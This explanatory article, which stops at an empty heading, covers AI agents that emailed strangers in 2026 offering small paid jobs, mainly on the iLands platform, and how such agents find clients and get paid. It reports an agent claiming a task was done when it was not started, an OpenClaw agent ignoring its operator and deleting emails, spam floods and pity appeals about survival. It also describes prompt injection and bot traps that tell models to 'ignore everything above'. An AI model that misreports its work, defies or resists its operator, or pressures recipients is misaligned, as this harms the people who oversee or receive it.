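# AI agents that look for paid work, and who answers for them

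## What does it mean for an AI agent to look for paid work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so it can take actions (sending an email, running code, moving money) as well as produce text. In 2026, agents began writing to strangers, mostly by email, to offer small services for money. For example, they have offered to fact-check an article or write a research brief on a company's competitors, each for $20. In some of the emails, the agent says that it is a program and needs the money to keep running.

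"Looking for work" is shorthand here. An agent sends offers because someone gave it a goal, a way to send email and often a budget that shrinks with use, and because the model, given these inputs, generated the text of an offer. This is enough to explain why the email exists, but it doesn't settle who should answer for it.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can draft a sales email, but it needs other software to send it. That software gives the model a long text containing the goal, a list of tools with instructions for using them, and notes from earlier work. When the model's response contains a request in the right format (search this forum, open that page, send this message), the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The loop continues until the model produces a final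 answer, someone stops it, or the money runs out.

*I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* describes an example of this loop from August 2026. Its author, Jay, left a comment about his database program, DB Pro, in a thread of more than a thousand comments on a forum popular with programmers. Two agents picked out the comment, read the product's website, found his email address and wrote to him. One email, from an agent called Razzlo, named six competing products and offered a research brief on the field for a flat $20, with delivery in 48 hours. Each of those steps would take one or more turns of the loop, such as running a search, opening a page, drafting the email or sending it.

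Two further parts, memory and a scheduler, let an agent run for days. A model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the software saves notes to files and later puts them back into the model's input. If the notes are lost, the agent loses track of its work. The scheduler starts the loop at set times or when a message arrives, so no person has to type a prompt. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a research report on agents observed over three weeks that February, says that such systems, unlike chatbots, "do not merely describe actions, they perform them."

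Every turn of the loop costs money. Model providers charge for each token, a fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes, and a long task requires running a long text through the model repeatedly. A short job can be very cheap (a quick automated check of a code change cost about $0.002, according to one agent's newsletter), but an agent that runs around the clock builds up a bill. Somebody has to load and refill the token budget, the prepaid credit that the agent's actions use up.

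### Who stands around an agent

The operator is the person or firm that sets the agent up, gives it a goal and can, in principle, switch it off. The platform is the company that hosts agents and supplies their memory, tools and accounts. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent runs on. The recipient is whoever opens the agent's email, usually without having asked for it.

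Razzlo ran on a platform called iLands. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that users set up the agents, the company provides the infrastructure, and the agents' earnings can pay for the tokens they use. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, according to Inc. Russia, citing a report in *Nature*. So at least three parties were behind the $20 offer to Jay. He could see only iLands, which the email's last line gave as its origin. The email did not name the user who had created Razzlo or the company whose model wrote the pitch.

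The same person can also fill more than one role. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both its operator and its platform, so there is no hosting company to complain to.

### Three arrangements that look alike in an inbox

AI agents that email people for money do so under at least three different arrangements, which differ in where the money goes and in whom the recipient could find if something went wrong. Press coverage tends to treat them all as one phenomenon.

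**An agent selling its operator's product.** The other email Jay received that day came from the "CMO agent" (chief marketing officer) of a product called Organ. The agent questioned his 40% discount and described the email as "doing my job". This is close to ordinary sales mail, since the revenue would go to a business that has a website. The agent also claimed that Organ "is operated by its own agents", which, if true, makes it harder to say who the operator is.

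The case of Elif, an AI agent, is better documented but less clear-cut. In spring 2026 Elif emailed Julien Danjou, of the software company Mergify, about a tool that scores pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Maintainers of free software were receiving a flood of poor, machine-written pull requests, and the tool would help sort them. Danjou recalls in *An AI Agent Emailed Me* that he found the pitch thoughtful and wrote back to ask how many customers there were. Elif replied that there were none, one week after launch, and only then disclosed that it was an AI agent. It said its operator, "Lee", was an AI researcher in Arizona who had given it a small budget and a mission to build something useful. Danjou kept corresponding with Elif and called the conversation more useful than most of the sales mail he gets from people. He also acknowledged that Elif might have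 sent 500 such emails that day, and that its candour might be the sales technique.

Danjou assumed that Lee had built the product and then set an agent to sell it. But *I Built the Tool Maintainers Actually Need*, a post in the newsletter published under Elif's name, presents the tool as the agent's own work, begun after maintainers' systems had closed its earlier code submissions. The newsletter's archive, Elif (2026), dates the post to 25 March and values the failed submissions at $800, which the agent had hoped to collect as bounties (rewards for fixing a listed problem). The tool was open source, with a free tier, and users supplied their own account with a model provider, so it might have earned nothing at first even if Danjou had said yes. The opening issue, Elif's account of its "mission", gives a wallet balance of about $25. *The Crash Day* claims total revenue of between $3 and $9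 by 9 April.

So Elif was selling a project that it shared in some way with its operator, on a small budget. The newsletter is clearer about who was in charge. In later issues, Elif reports that the operator gave it administrator rights on a laptop and vetoed a chat feature it had built for a public platform. In another issue, Elif discusses a task that it had reported as complete but had not started, and blames faulty tools. That is a good reason to be cautious about everything else in the newsletter, since nearly all that is known about Elif comes from Elif itself.

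**Some agents have their own budget on a platform**, as Razzlo does. The agent sells its services, and the proceeds help keep it running. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) described iLands agents as bots trying "to keep their own lights on". According to Inc. Russia, an agent whose credit runs out goes dormant until it earns more or its user buys more. The founder estimates that users still buy about 80% of the tokens. Most of the money therefore comes from the people who set the agents up, so the separate budget is more a bookkeeping rule than a sign of independence.

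People can build the same arrangement without a platform that specialises in it. *I am an AI* (Luo Luo Zi, 2026), a post on a site for software developers, purports to come from an AI assistant whose human told it on 7 March to earn its operating costs or be "permanently shut down" when its starting capital ran out. Nobody has independently verified the story. If it is true, the urgency in such messages comes from a rule that the agent's operator chose and could lift with a small payment, and a recipient who feels sorry for the agent is responding to that choice.

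**An agent may claim to act alone while its operator is unknown.** Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and the software business, reported an email of this kind on 25 August 2026. The sender's claims about itself remain unconfirmed. The security expert Bruce Schneier received two comparable emails. He printed both on 2 September in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, so readers can see how much information a recipient has for judging such claims.

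One came from "Tenner", which introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, "not a person operating one". It said it had full control of a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for model use, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. Its three rules were not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or get round identity checks, and never to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

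If the email is accurate, Tenner did have an operator, who chose the server, the sum, the deadline and the rules. "Autonomous" here can only mean that no one approved each message before it went out. Tenner asked Schneier for nothing. It was meant to earn the money elsewhere, and its email reported what had got in the way. The other message, from "agentatwork", described a survey of website signup forms and didn't mention an operator.

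A reader of Schneier's blog asked how autonomous these agents are, and suggested that people might be passing off their own odd behaviour as a machine's. "Possibly," Schneier replied, adding that both emails read like AI writing. An email's style can suggest that a model wrote it, but cannot show whether a person requested, edited or sent it.

### What made this possible in 2025 and 2026

AI agents can look for paid work partly because models can now pursue one task for hours without a person correcting them at every step. Tenner's email, if true, describes twenty hours of attempts to open accounts and find paying work. Jay points out that a cold email mentioning your product, your prices and something you once wrote on a forum used to take the sender a few minutes, which limited how many such emails anyone sent. An agent can do the reading for every name on a list, so the sender's time now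 limits the number much less.

The rest is software that gives a model access to mail, files and accounts. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Its name has changed several times, which can make the early coverage confusing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the names through the project's own records. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, then became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to its trademark, and OpenClaw on 30 January. By the middle of February, Willison (2026) noted, it had 196,000 stars (a sort of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

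OpenClaw is an agent that people install and run on their own machines (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*). The user connects it to a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and gives it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that early users were calling it "AI with hands". Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) described the boom as a massive uncontrolled experiment with semi-autonomous bots, arriving just as AI coding tools let people without technical skills make their own software.

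OpenClaw is only one way to build an agent that writes to strangers, and neither of the emails that Schneier printed names the software behind it. But it made the do-it-yourself version easy, in which the operator keeps the machine, the accounts and the memory files, and no platform stands in between. Cryptocurrency removed another obstacle. A program can generate the key to a new wallet in seconds, whereas a bank wants proof of identity before it opens an account. (Luo Luo Zi's post lists "no bank account" first among its limitations.)

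### Liability, identification, stopping

In July, an interviewee told *Fortune* that agents cannot yet participate fully in the online economy because payments and liability remain unsolved (Osmonbekov, 2026). Liability is only part of what people mean when they ask who is responsible for an agent. The word "responsible" covers three separate questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

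Liability concerns who owes what to whom. Suppose Jay had paid Razzlo $20, received a brief full of errors and used it to set his prices. He might try to recover his money from the user who created Razzlo, from iLands or from the company whose model wrote the brief, and each could blame the others.

Identification concerns whether the recipient could find the operator. Danjou had a first name, an occupation and a state for Elif's operator, which is much more than Schneier had for Tenner's operator. A court might be willing to hold an operator liable, but the recipient would still have no name to put on the claim.

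Stopping concerns who can halt the agent, and how fast. An incident from February 2026 suggests that an agent can be hard to stop even when its operator is known. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, was running an OpenClaw agent that ignored her instructions and deleted hundreds of her emails. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with a summary marked as AI-generated, she repeatedly tried to stop it remotely and eventually had to intervene physically. With Tenner, by contrast, the company renting out the server could shut the agent down immediately without knowing who had set it to work.

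## What happened when iLands agents wrote to strangers in 2026?

Razzlo, the agent that offered Jay a research brief for $20, ran on iLands. So did most of the agents that have written to scientists, according to researchers' accounts in *Nature*, as reported by Inc. Russia. iLands is the best documented case of agents looking for paid work, largely because its agents wrote to so many journalists and academics who published the emails. Most public information about the company comes from its own announcements and its founder's posts.

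### An app for making agents

PawLogic, an AI start-up, opened iLands to the public on 27 July 2026 after a three-week trial. In its press release, *iLands launches* (2026), the company says people could first download the app that day, but it dates the official launch a day earlier. It describes the founder, Kaixin Tang, as a Tsinghua University alumnus and former executive at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and SenseTime. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, an article for the news site Futurism, Tangermann (2026) reported that he could not independently verify Tang's identity. But Ernie Smith, who writes Tedium, concluded that Tang appears to be a real person with a background at ByteDance. Tang's co-founder, Lijin Chen, later answered *Nature*'s questions.

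The release presents iLands more as a society of agents than as a place to hire them. Agents can take jobs from people, hire one another, save, and lend. According to PawLogic, a group of agents formed a mutual-aid club called Sanctuary during the trial and pooled credit to rescue members that were running out of it. When the platform capped daily transfers, Sanctuary began recording IOUs. PawLogic, which has a commercial interest in the story, says nobody scripted any of this. The company plans to train future models on records of what agents do and how people respond. It also hopes to build a model that predicts how agents would react to changes such as a new pricing rule. So the company can benefit from an agent's activity even if the agent never sells anything.

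Making an iLands agent takes no programming. A Croatian journalist followed two of them, Lelo and Kaja, for Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), whose title means "How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks". The user registers in the app, chooses a name and whether the agent is a person or some other creature, and describes it in any language or ticks preset traits. The agent then draws its own portrait, and the app encourages user and agent to sign a contract. Lelo was ready within seconds on 1 October. Once created, an agent keeps planning and sending messages while its user is offline.

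Lelo ran on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The alternatives at the time were Claude, Qwen, GPT, Grok and GLM. Lider attributes the DeepSeek model's popularity on the platform to its low price, which makes the same budget last longer.

### Tokens and Deep Rest

On iLands, a "token" is a unit of credit. In a post that Ernie Smith (2026) shared on 10 September, Tang called tokens the agents' metabolism and valued 1,000 of them at roughly $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent was spending about 230 a day.

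An average agent costs about 23 cents a day to run, so its starting grant lasts two to six weeks. If the agent spent an entire $20 fee on tokens at Tang's rate, one sale would keep it running for almost three months.

iLands calls the dormant state of an agent without credit Deep Rest. The agent's memory survives it. Lider gives the minimum for waking an agent as 3,000 tokens, or about $3. Few agents had run out when Tang wrote his post: 173 were in Deep Rest, against more than 27,000 living on the platform. Many were probably still using their starting grants.

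Tang also wrote that iLands had not invented the scarcity, because electricity and computing cost money, and that the company was paying much of the bill. Both statements may be true, but if PawLogic subsidises the agents, when an agent runs out depends partly on how much PawLogic chooses to pay.

Lelo used up its credit in 11 days. It advertised caricatures at 250 tokens and sets of jokes at 300, with the first one-liner free. It earned 1,050 tokens, about a dollar, all from one user it had been chatting with for days. It spent these and its grant of 5,000, then went into Deep Rest. Kaja also went into Deep Rest, after sending a series of messages that said, more or less, that it wasn't asking for anything, only counting. The Lider journalist found these messages passive-aggressive and felt some guilt about the outcome. The journalist thinks iLands makes its money from people who have become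 attached to their agents and pay to keep them awake. The founder's estimate that users buy about 80% of the tokens is consistent with this.

The number of iLands agents is uncertain. The founders told *Nature* that about 70,000 were active, as Inc. Russia reported, while Mint (2026) found more than 81,000 on the company's website on 25 September. Lider put the number above 90,000 in October. By 23 October, iLands' home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, showed 77,508. All these figures come from the company, and the home page counts agents as "active" if they are in normal or low-power mode, but not if they are in Deep Rest. The October drop could mean that agents were running out of credit faster than users were making new ones, although the earlier counts may have used another definition. None of the figures measures how many agents send email.

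### Pip's email to Henry Shevlin

The most famous of the emails went in September to Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who works on AI ethics. The sender introduced itself as Pip, an AI agent about 12 days old. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, a Czech article that quotes and summarises the email, lists Pip's services as photorealistic portraits, character illustrations, voice recordings and web research. Pip wrote that it wanted small paid jobs rather than help, and that its current funds would last about two and a half months.

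Pip was looking for work well before its reserve would run out. The reserve was also unusually large for an iLands agent. At the average rate of spending, two and a half months would take about 17,000 tokens, well above the biggest starting grant. If the two-and-a-half-month figure was right, Pip was either spending much less than average or had already received credit from someone. It is unclear from SMARTmania's summary of the email which was the case.

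Pip mentioned Shevlin's research on machine minds and reminded him of his remark that a thoughtful email from an autonomous agent would have seemed like science fiction a few years earlier. It then asked him where it might find customers. Shevlin ordered a two-page text from Pip about its career so far and how it sees itself, for $50, according to SMARTmania.

Accounts differ over who paid the $50, but the evidence points to Shevlin. A Lithuanian report, Diena.lt's *DI agentas savarankiškai kreipėsi į Kembridžo profesorių, ieškodamas mokamo darbo*, also says he commissioned the two pages, though it gives no price. On its home page, iLands likewise describes an email, then a reply, then a paid commission. At Tang's exchange rate, $50 would keep an average agent running for about seven months.

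SMARTmania reports that Shevlin told Sky News he found the message strange but charming. He was more surprised by how many people were taken aback that an AI could contact someone unprompted, since another agent had already written to ask him whether it might be conscious. He expects such approaches to become more common. According to Diena.lt, he also cautioned that an agent's humanlike writing does not prove that it is conscious or can feel anything.

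This sale is not a sign of ordinary demand for Pip's services. Shevlin studies machine minds, and he bought an agent's description of itself, which few other people have a professional reason to want. Even he passed over the portraits and voice recordings that Pip had set out to sell.

### The September flood

Pip's email was one of a great many. Lider dates the outbreak to September, when agents discovered that they could email people outside the platform. The volume rose that month, but the emails had begun earlier. Jay received his in August, and Tangermann counted more than a dozen messages to Futurism in the six weeks before 15 September, which puts the first of them within a couple of weeks of the launch.

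Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, began noticing the emails on 9 September. He told Koebler, of 404 Media, that he had received roughly 40 within a week, some of them less than half an hour apart. According to Inc. Russia, *Nature* reported more than 50 in a week. The two counts may cover slightly different days, and Sebo described the first as rough. Nearly all the emails opened with a reference to his research. A few then just posed a question, such as what it means for an AI to have a body, but most requested a donation or offered work for pay. Sebo answered none of them because there were too many and he was unsure how one should respond to such a message.

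Smith received messages over the same days. On 10 September he reported at least six in two days, and when he published his article in Tedium on 11 September, he reported more than a dozen in three days. The typical fee was around $25. The first message, from an agent called Leo Ashford, corrected a poem on the error page of Smith's website. The poem repeats a myth that the "404" error is named after a room at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The agent then said it did this kind of work for money.

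404 Media received stranger offers. Koebler lists an agent that had found small errors in obscure, out-of-print maps, one that offered to describe what appears in street-view images, and one that offered to explain what an AI agent is for a fee. Another claimed to be watching surveillance cameras that cities had left exposed on the internet, and offered to report what happened and when. If that was true, the service raised a privacy problem for people who had never received an email from an agent. Several agents offered news tips about their own failure to find customers. In Koebler's judgement, much of what the agents proposed was work no one would ever pay for.

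An agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, an AI-generated portrait for $20 and explained in emotional terms that the money would help it survive. He was mostly amused, Inc. Russia reports. But he also told *Nature* that he worried about agents whose aims diverge from people's, particularly when the agents need resources to keep operating, according to Mint.

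An iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, to share his data on possibly fraudulent research papers for a project of its own. The agent identified itself as an AI and promised not to pass the data on, and the proposal looked well-meant, according to newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, a Greek account of the *Nature* article. Barnett declined because he couldn't tell where the data would end up or who would benefit.

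Barnett had good reason to be careful. At least two firms, the platform and the model provider, would probably have handled his data, whatever the agent promised. One of them, PawLogic, had announced in July that it intended to train models on its agents' records. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted his data in particular, but the agent could not guarantee what would happen to it.

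### Yun and the appeal to pity

An agent called Yun sent Futurism the email that drew the harshest criticism. Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside iLands and that its listing had gone 26 days without an order. It said its budget shrank with every action, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me." Tangermann looked up Yun's profile and found what appeared to be an AI-generated picture of a preteen Asian child, beside text that included the line "once i decide you're mine, i stay." The reader was left to infer that a child would be unplugged if the money didn't come, an effect Tangermann called Dickensian.

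It is unclear who chose the picture. On iLands, the user describes the agent and the agent can draw its own portrait, so the child could have come from the user's description, the model, or both. The picture was on the profile page, and Tangermann does not report that the email claimed Yun was a child. His headline about agents "pretending to be children" goes slightly further than that evidence. Still, the platform displayed the picture next to an agent that was asking strangers for money, and PawLogic could have set rules for profile pictures regardless of who made them.

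To Yun's credit, it said in the email that it had not pitched to one publication because the publication had a policy against AI-written submissions, a rule that many human freelancers might have ignored. The email also appealed to pity. Both the appeal and the mention of the policy may have been meant to win the reader over, but the email alone isn't enough to establish that.

### Charm and anger

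Jay's reaction fell between Shevlin's and Tangermann's. He did not find the two emails he received scandalous, since they were short, relevant and disclosed that they came from an AI. But he pointed out that disclosure doesn't make a message welcome. A recorded sales call is still a nuisance when it is identified as a recording, and the recipient of an automated email still has to spend time reading it.

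Smith's anger was more personal, because he is a freelancer and the bots were offering to do his kind of research for about $25. "I'm being hustled by clankers," he wrote in Tedium, using a slang insult for robots. He also believed that the emails broke American spam law. The science site IFLScience normally gets pitches from human freelancers. In *iLands* (2026), it published a screenshot of a pitch from an agent and compared the whole situation to a dystopian version of hell for AI.

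The number of emails explains much of the difference. Shevlin and Jay were each responding to one or two well-aimed emails. Sebo and Smith received dozens between them within days, and a careful, personal opening is less charming the tenth time. This could happen without any agent behaving much worse than Pip. Each one searched for people likely to be interested, and the searches kept turning up the same people, such as a philosopher who writes about AI minds or a journalist with a public email address. Razzlo's promise of "no follow-up spam" didn't cover emails from other agents. If one in a thousand of 70,000 agents writes to Sebo once, he gets 70 emails.

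### The company's answer

Smith asked Tang for comment and received none. Tang did apologise publicly to Sebo, who had complained on X about at least 30 emails. He wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", as Koebler reported, but accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real. He wrote that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was continuing to review further controls: limits on how fast agents can send, ways for people to stop all contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would prevent many agents from approaching the same person.

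404 Media confirmed that the emails now had an unsubscribe link and that it worked for a single email or for everything from iLands. The link is useful because the second option also covers agents that have not written yet, but every recipient still has to get at least one unwanted message and act on it. Deduplication would have done more for Sebo because it addresses the cause of his 40 emails, but in the apology, Tang committed the company only to reviewing it.

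Tang's statement about directives is harder to assess, since PawLogic holds the records. The Croatian journalist's experience is consistent with it. Lider reports that Kaja emailed two Slovenian firms on its own initiative, offering to design a video-surveillance notice that would comply with Slovenian data protection law. Neither firm replied to Kaja or to the journalist's later inquiry, which included an apology for the agent. But Tang's statement is about instructions, and doesn't address how much a shrinking budget and access to email contributed to the agents contacting strangers.

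Chen told *Nature* that the founders had not expected agents to look for research partners, and knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher, according to Inc. Russia. Mint reports that the company described several protections: safety measures built into the underlying models, spam filters, platform rules, and a way for agents to report bad behaviour. Chen conceded that these could not guarantee that agents would never act maliciously, especially when users try to make them. The same is probably true of any platform that lets strangers create agents. A recipient therefore cannot take the iLands name at the bottom of an email as assurance that the sender is harmless.

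### After the apology

By October, agents could also advertise on anotherdoor.de, a public website that Lider says PawLogic owns too. Lelo learned about this from other agents and posted a listing there. Customers find a listing themselves, so it avoids the main complaint about the emails. Lelo earned nothing from the listing before running out of credit.

iLands presented some of the outreach as a success on its home page. As of 23 October, Pip was one of 20 agents featured there, with links to posts about it on X. Zack Addy, which had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, was also featured, and the company calls it the earliest verified dollar earner in its records. Another featured agent, Arden, had earned $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel. The company describes this as the first completed case of outside income in a programme called First Paycheck. iLands also featured Rob,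 a songwriting agent, and praised it for choosing a public storefront over cold outreach.

The agents were also spreading from email to X, where an email unsubscribe link does not stop them from replying to people. In August the company boasted that more than 700 of them had their own X accounts, Tangermann reported. According to the October page, 5,210 had published, interacted or updated a profile there at least once.

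## How does an agent reach clients and get paid?

An AI agent can easily offer to do a $20 job for a stranger, but collecting the money is much harder. This section follows Razzlo's offer to Jay because it is typical of what these agents sell, which is a few pages of text at a flat price. Jay's account covers only the offer, so the later steps described here are what would have had to happen if he had accepted.

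### Finding Jay and writing to him

Razzlo needed a search tool and web access to find Jay. Websites are the gatekeepers at this step, and some block automated visitors. But people who want customers publish their names, products and email addresses, so an agent can usually find somebody to write to.

Contacting Jay on the forum where he had commented would have been harder, because a program needs an account to post and websites concentrate their defences against bots at sign-up. They set captchas (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), block connections from data centres, and restrict what new accounts can do. An agent called Colony-0, whose creator told it to earn $100 in Bitcoin, reported trying more than 20 platforms in 72 hours and getting into five. It said it was blocked by bot detection at X, a captcha at GitLab, and a sign-up process at GitHub that required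 a Google login. Nobody has verified this report, and its figures are inconsistent. Colony-0 valued its total earnings of 49 satoshis (tiny fractions of a bitcoin) at about 3 cents, but they were worth about 1.6 cents at the exchange rate implied by its own target.

Some sign-up forms now contain traps for language models, which the agent "agentatwork" described in its email to Schneier. It had looked at Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, and found 257 that required a written application. Eight of those included an instruction aimed at bots in their forms. The largest forum told any bot reading the form to ignore everything above and answer a simple sum. A naive model reveals itself by answering the sum, which a person would skip. Another forum hid its instruction in characters that don't show up on a screen. The eight forums were only about 3% of the 257, as agentatwork acknowledged,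 but by its count they had roughly an eighth of the network's users.

Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it without signing up for anything at the recipient's end. This is probably much of the reason agents contact people by email.

Writing the message is the easiest part. The model provider's training and usage rules may prevent some messages, and the platform, if there is one, can also block them, but neither company has much reason to stop a polite offer of a research brief. Sometimes the pitch is also a free sample. According to Tedium, Leo Ashford, the agent that corrected the error page on Smith's website, told him that its job was to "pick a forgotten corner of the web" and check it against primary sources, as it had just done with his poem.

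### How a mail server decides

When Razzlo sends its email, its mail server connects to Jay's. Jay's server can refuse the message, put it in his inbox, or file it as spam. The server has little information about the sender, so mail providers have developed several checks.

A sender can type any address in the "From" line, so the address alone doesn't prove who sent a message. Three sender authentication standards address this problem. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail in its name. Under DKIM, the owner publishes a cryptographic key, the sending server signs each message with a matching secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against the published key. DMARC links these checks to the address that the recipient sees and lets the domain's owner specify how other servers should treat messages that fail. A message that passes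 very probably came from the domain it names, but its sender could still be dishonest, since spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

Reverse DNS lets a mail server check the machine that sent a message. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name, such as a website's address, into the number of a machine on the internet, and reverse DNS turns the number back into a name. Only the organisation that controls the block of numbers, usually a hosting company, can create the reverse DNS entry or let a customer set it. Properly run mail servers normally have an entry. Hijacked home computers, a traditional source of spam, often lack a suitable one, so some mail servers refuse messages from any machine without one.

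Mail providers also look at the sender's reputation. They record how many people reported earlier messages from the same domain or machine as spam, and how many of those messages went to addresses that don't exist. They also share lists of known offenders. A new server has no history, which counts against it. A cheap rented server may have a bad reputation because of its previous user or other servers in the same data centre.

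### A shared domain or a server of one's own

An agent on a platform avoids most of these difficulties because the company running the platform can set up authentication and reverse DNS once for all its agents, and a new agent starts with the reputation built up by earlier mail. According to Tedium, all the agents' emails to Smith came from the domain iLands.app. Smith doesn't discuss the domain's technical settings, but they were probably correct, since dozens of messages reached him and other recipients.

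The agents would share a bad reputation in the same way. If enough people report iLands mail as spam, mail providers may start filtering all of it, including an agent's first message. A recipient can also block the whole domain with a single filter. So PawLogic has a commercial reason to restrain its agents, whether or not it cares about recipients like Sebo.

An agent with its own server has to build a reputation from nothing. The email from agentatwork to Schneier opened with a note that a provider had relayed it through another domain, because agentatwork's own machine couldn't deliver to most mail providers. The note included an invitation to verify the sender on agentatwork's website. A careful recipient would want to do so, since a message supposedly from one domain that arrives from another looks a lot like phishing.

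Other email services prevent agents from contacting strangers. Broodnet, which sells mailboxes for agents, lets them receive mail from anyone but send it only to their operator and to other agents in the same account. Razzlo could not have written to Jay from a Broodnet mailbox. The company says people often ask what the point of such an inbox is, and it answers that agents can do plenty with an email address without messaging strangers.

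### The reply and the work

Suppose Jay writes back to order the brief. Razzlo needs a mailbox that can receive his reply, a record of its offer and price, and enough credit to do the work. An agent that runs out of credit before the reply arrives could lose the customer.

The reply also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which a malicious client puts orders in an email, such as a demand for the agent's private files. This can work because a model receives Jay's email as text alongside its operator's instructions and can't reliably tell which to obey. The sign-up traps on Lemmy use the same weakness against bots. Agents with public addresses also get ordinary nuisance mail. Koebler reported that one agent complained to 404 Media that a stranger had cold-emailed it to demand free content, "with tighter deadlines and worse manners".

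Delivery is simple when the product is text. Razzlo can send the brief as another email, and only Jay has to approve it. An agent that sells code may need an account on a site such as GitHub, one of the sites that kept Colony-0 out.

Sending a file doesn't prove that the work is good. Razzlo's brief could be full of mistakes, or Razzlo could report that it had finished when it hadn't started, as Elif once did. Research also raises the question of who should get the credit for what an agent produces. Barnett, the statistician who declined to share his data, asked this, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). A scientist who wanted to publish the work would have to answer that question, though Jay could ignore it if he only wanted a private brief on his competitors.

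Jay and Razzlo also have to decide whether payment or delivery comes first. If Jay pays first, he may get nothing, and if Razzlo delivers first, Jay may not pay. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr handle this with escrow, holding the client's money until the client accepts the work. But to use escrow this way, an agent needs an account with the marketplace and somewhere to receive the money.

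### Why payment is harder than mail

A mail server can accept a message from a machine whose owner is unknown, but banks and payment firms must establish who a customer is before they open an account or pay money out. Laws against money laundering require this check, known as KYC, for "know your customer". A person typically supplies a name, an address and an identity document. A company supplies its registration and the names of the people who own or control it.

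An AI agent can't hold a bank account, because the account holder has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property and make contracts. So if a client pays by card or bank transfer, the money has to go to an account in somebody else's name, normally the operator's or the platform's.

This matters much less for some agents than for others. The business behind Organ's "CMO agent" can take payments like any other software company. A platform can collect money from outside and credit the agent with tokens, and payments between its own users need no bank. When an iLands user paid Lelo in tokens, for example, the company only had to change the balances in its own records. The problem is serious for an agent that runs on its own server and isn't allowed to use its operator's name.

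The other obstacle is the delay before a seller gets paid. A card payment may look instant to Jay, but the seller generally waits days for the money, and payment firms often hold a new seller's first takings for longer. One reason is that a customer can dispute a card payment long after making it. If the payment firm has already paid a seller who then disappears, it may have to bear the loss. The delay protects Jay if the brief is bad, but an agent with a small balance and a daily bill could run out of credit before the money arrives.

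### What wallets and x402 change

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank. The wallet is essentially a secret key for authorising payments and an address for receiving them. An agent can also avoid the swings in Bitcoin's price by using a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep each coin worth one dollar. Stablecoin payments can settle in seconds, so the agent doesn't have to wait days to be paid.

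But most of these wallets start with a person's money. *Autonomous AI Agent*, a lesson for developers from the blockchain network Avalanche, has the developer give the agent a separate wallet with a limited budget, which it can spend without anyone approving each purchase. If the agent makes foolish purchases or someone steals its key, the developer can lose only what is in that wallet.

Some wallet providers add their own checks. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, requires the user of its agent wallet to accept its terms and enter a one-time password sent by email. The login expires after seven days. But Circle says in its instructions that a user who gives an agent access to the inbox lets it log in on the user's behalf. Entering the password therefore shows only that a person or an agent can read a particular inbox, which is much less than a bank would want to know.

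The best-known payment scheme for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers set aside decades ago and that websites rarely used. A purchase works as follows:

1. The agent's software requests something from a website, such as a set of data.
2. The website returns the 402 code with a price and the address of a wallet.
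3. The software signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The seller, or an intermediary acting for it, checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain, and the website sends the data.

The buyer doesn't open an account. dns.ninja's *x402 Payment API*, a page describing one such paid data service, says that any buyer whose wallet holds USDC on Coinbase's Base network can start making queries immediately. Buyers get the data as soon as the system verifies their payment, and final settlement typically follows within seconds. The same data is available free elsewhere, but with a limit on how fast anyone can request it, so buyers are paying to avoid that limit.

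Two readers commenting on Schneier's blog post made a similar proposal for the whole web, to charge bots a tiny fraction of a cent for access instead of trying to keep them all out. The fee would make it expensive to send millions of requests, but it wouldn't show who was sending them. One person could run thousands of agents that each pay the fee. Erik Reppel, the founder of x402, made the same point, according to Blockchain News: "Payments are the 'how' of agentic commerce, but identity is the 'who'". He was promoting a product that adds an identity check to x402.

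In Razzlo's sale to Jay, x402 would mainly help Razzlo buy data for the brief. Razzlo could also use it to sell briefs to other programs that have wallets. But Jay is a person with an email account and probably a bank card. To pay a stranger $20 in USDC, he would first have to get some, usually from an exchange that checks his identity. He would also give up the right to dispute the payment, which he would have with a card, because nobody can simply reverse a transfer on a blockchain. If Razzlo's operator wanted the earnings as dollars in a bank account, the operator would normally have to pass an identity check too.

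### Tenner's twenty hours

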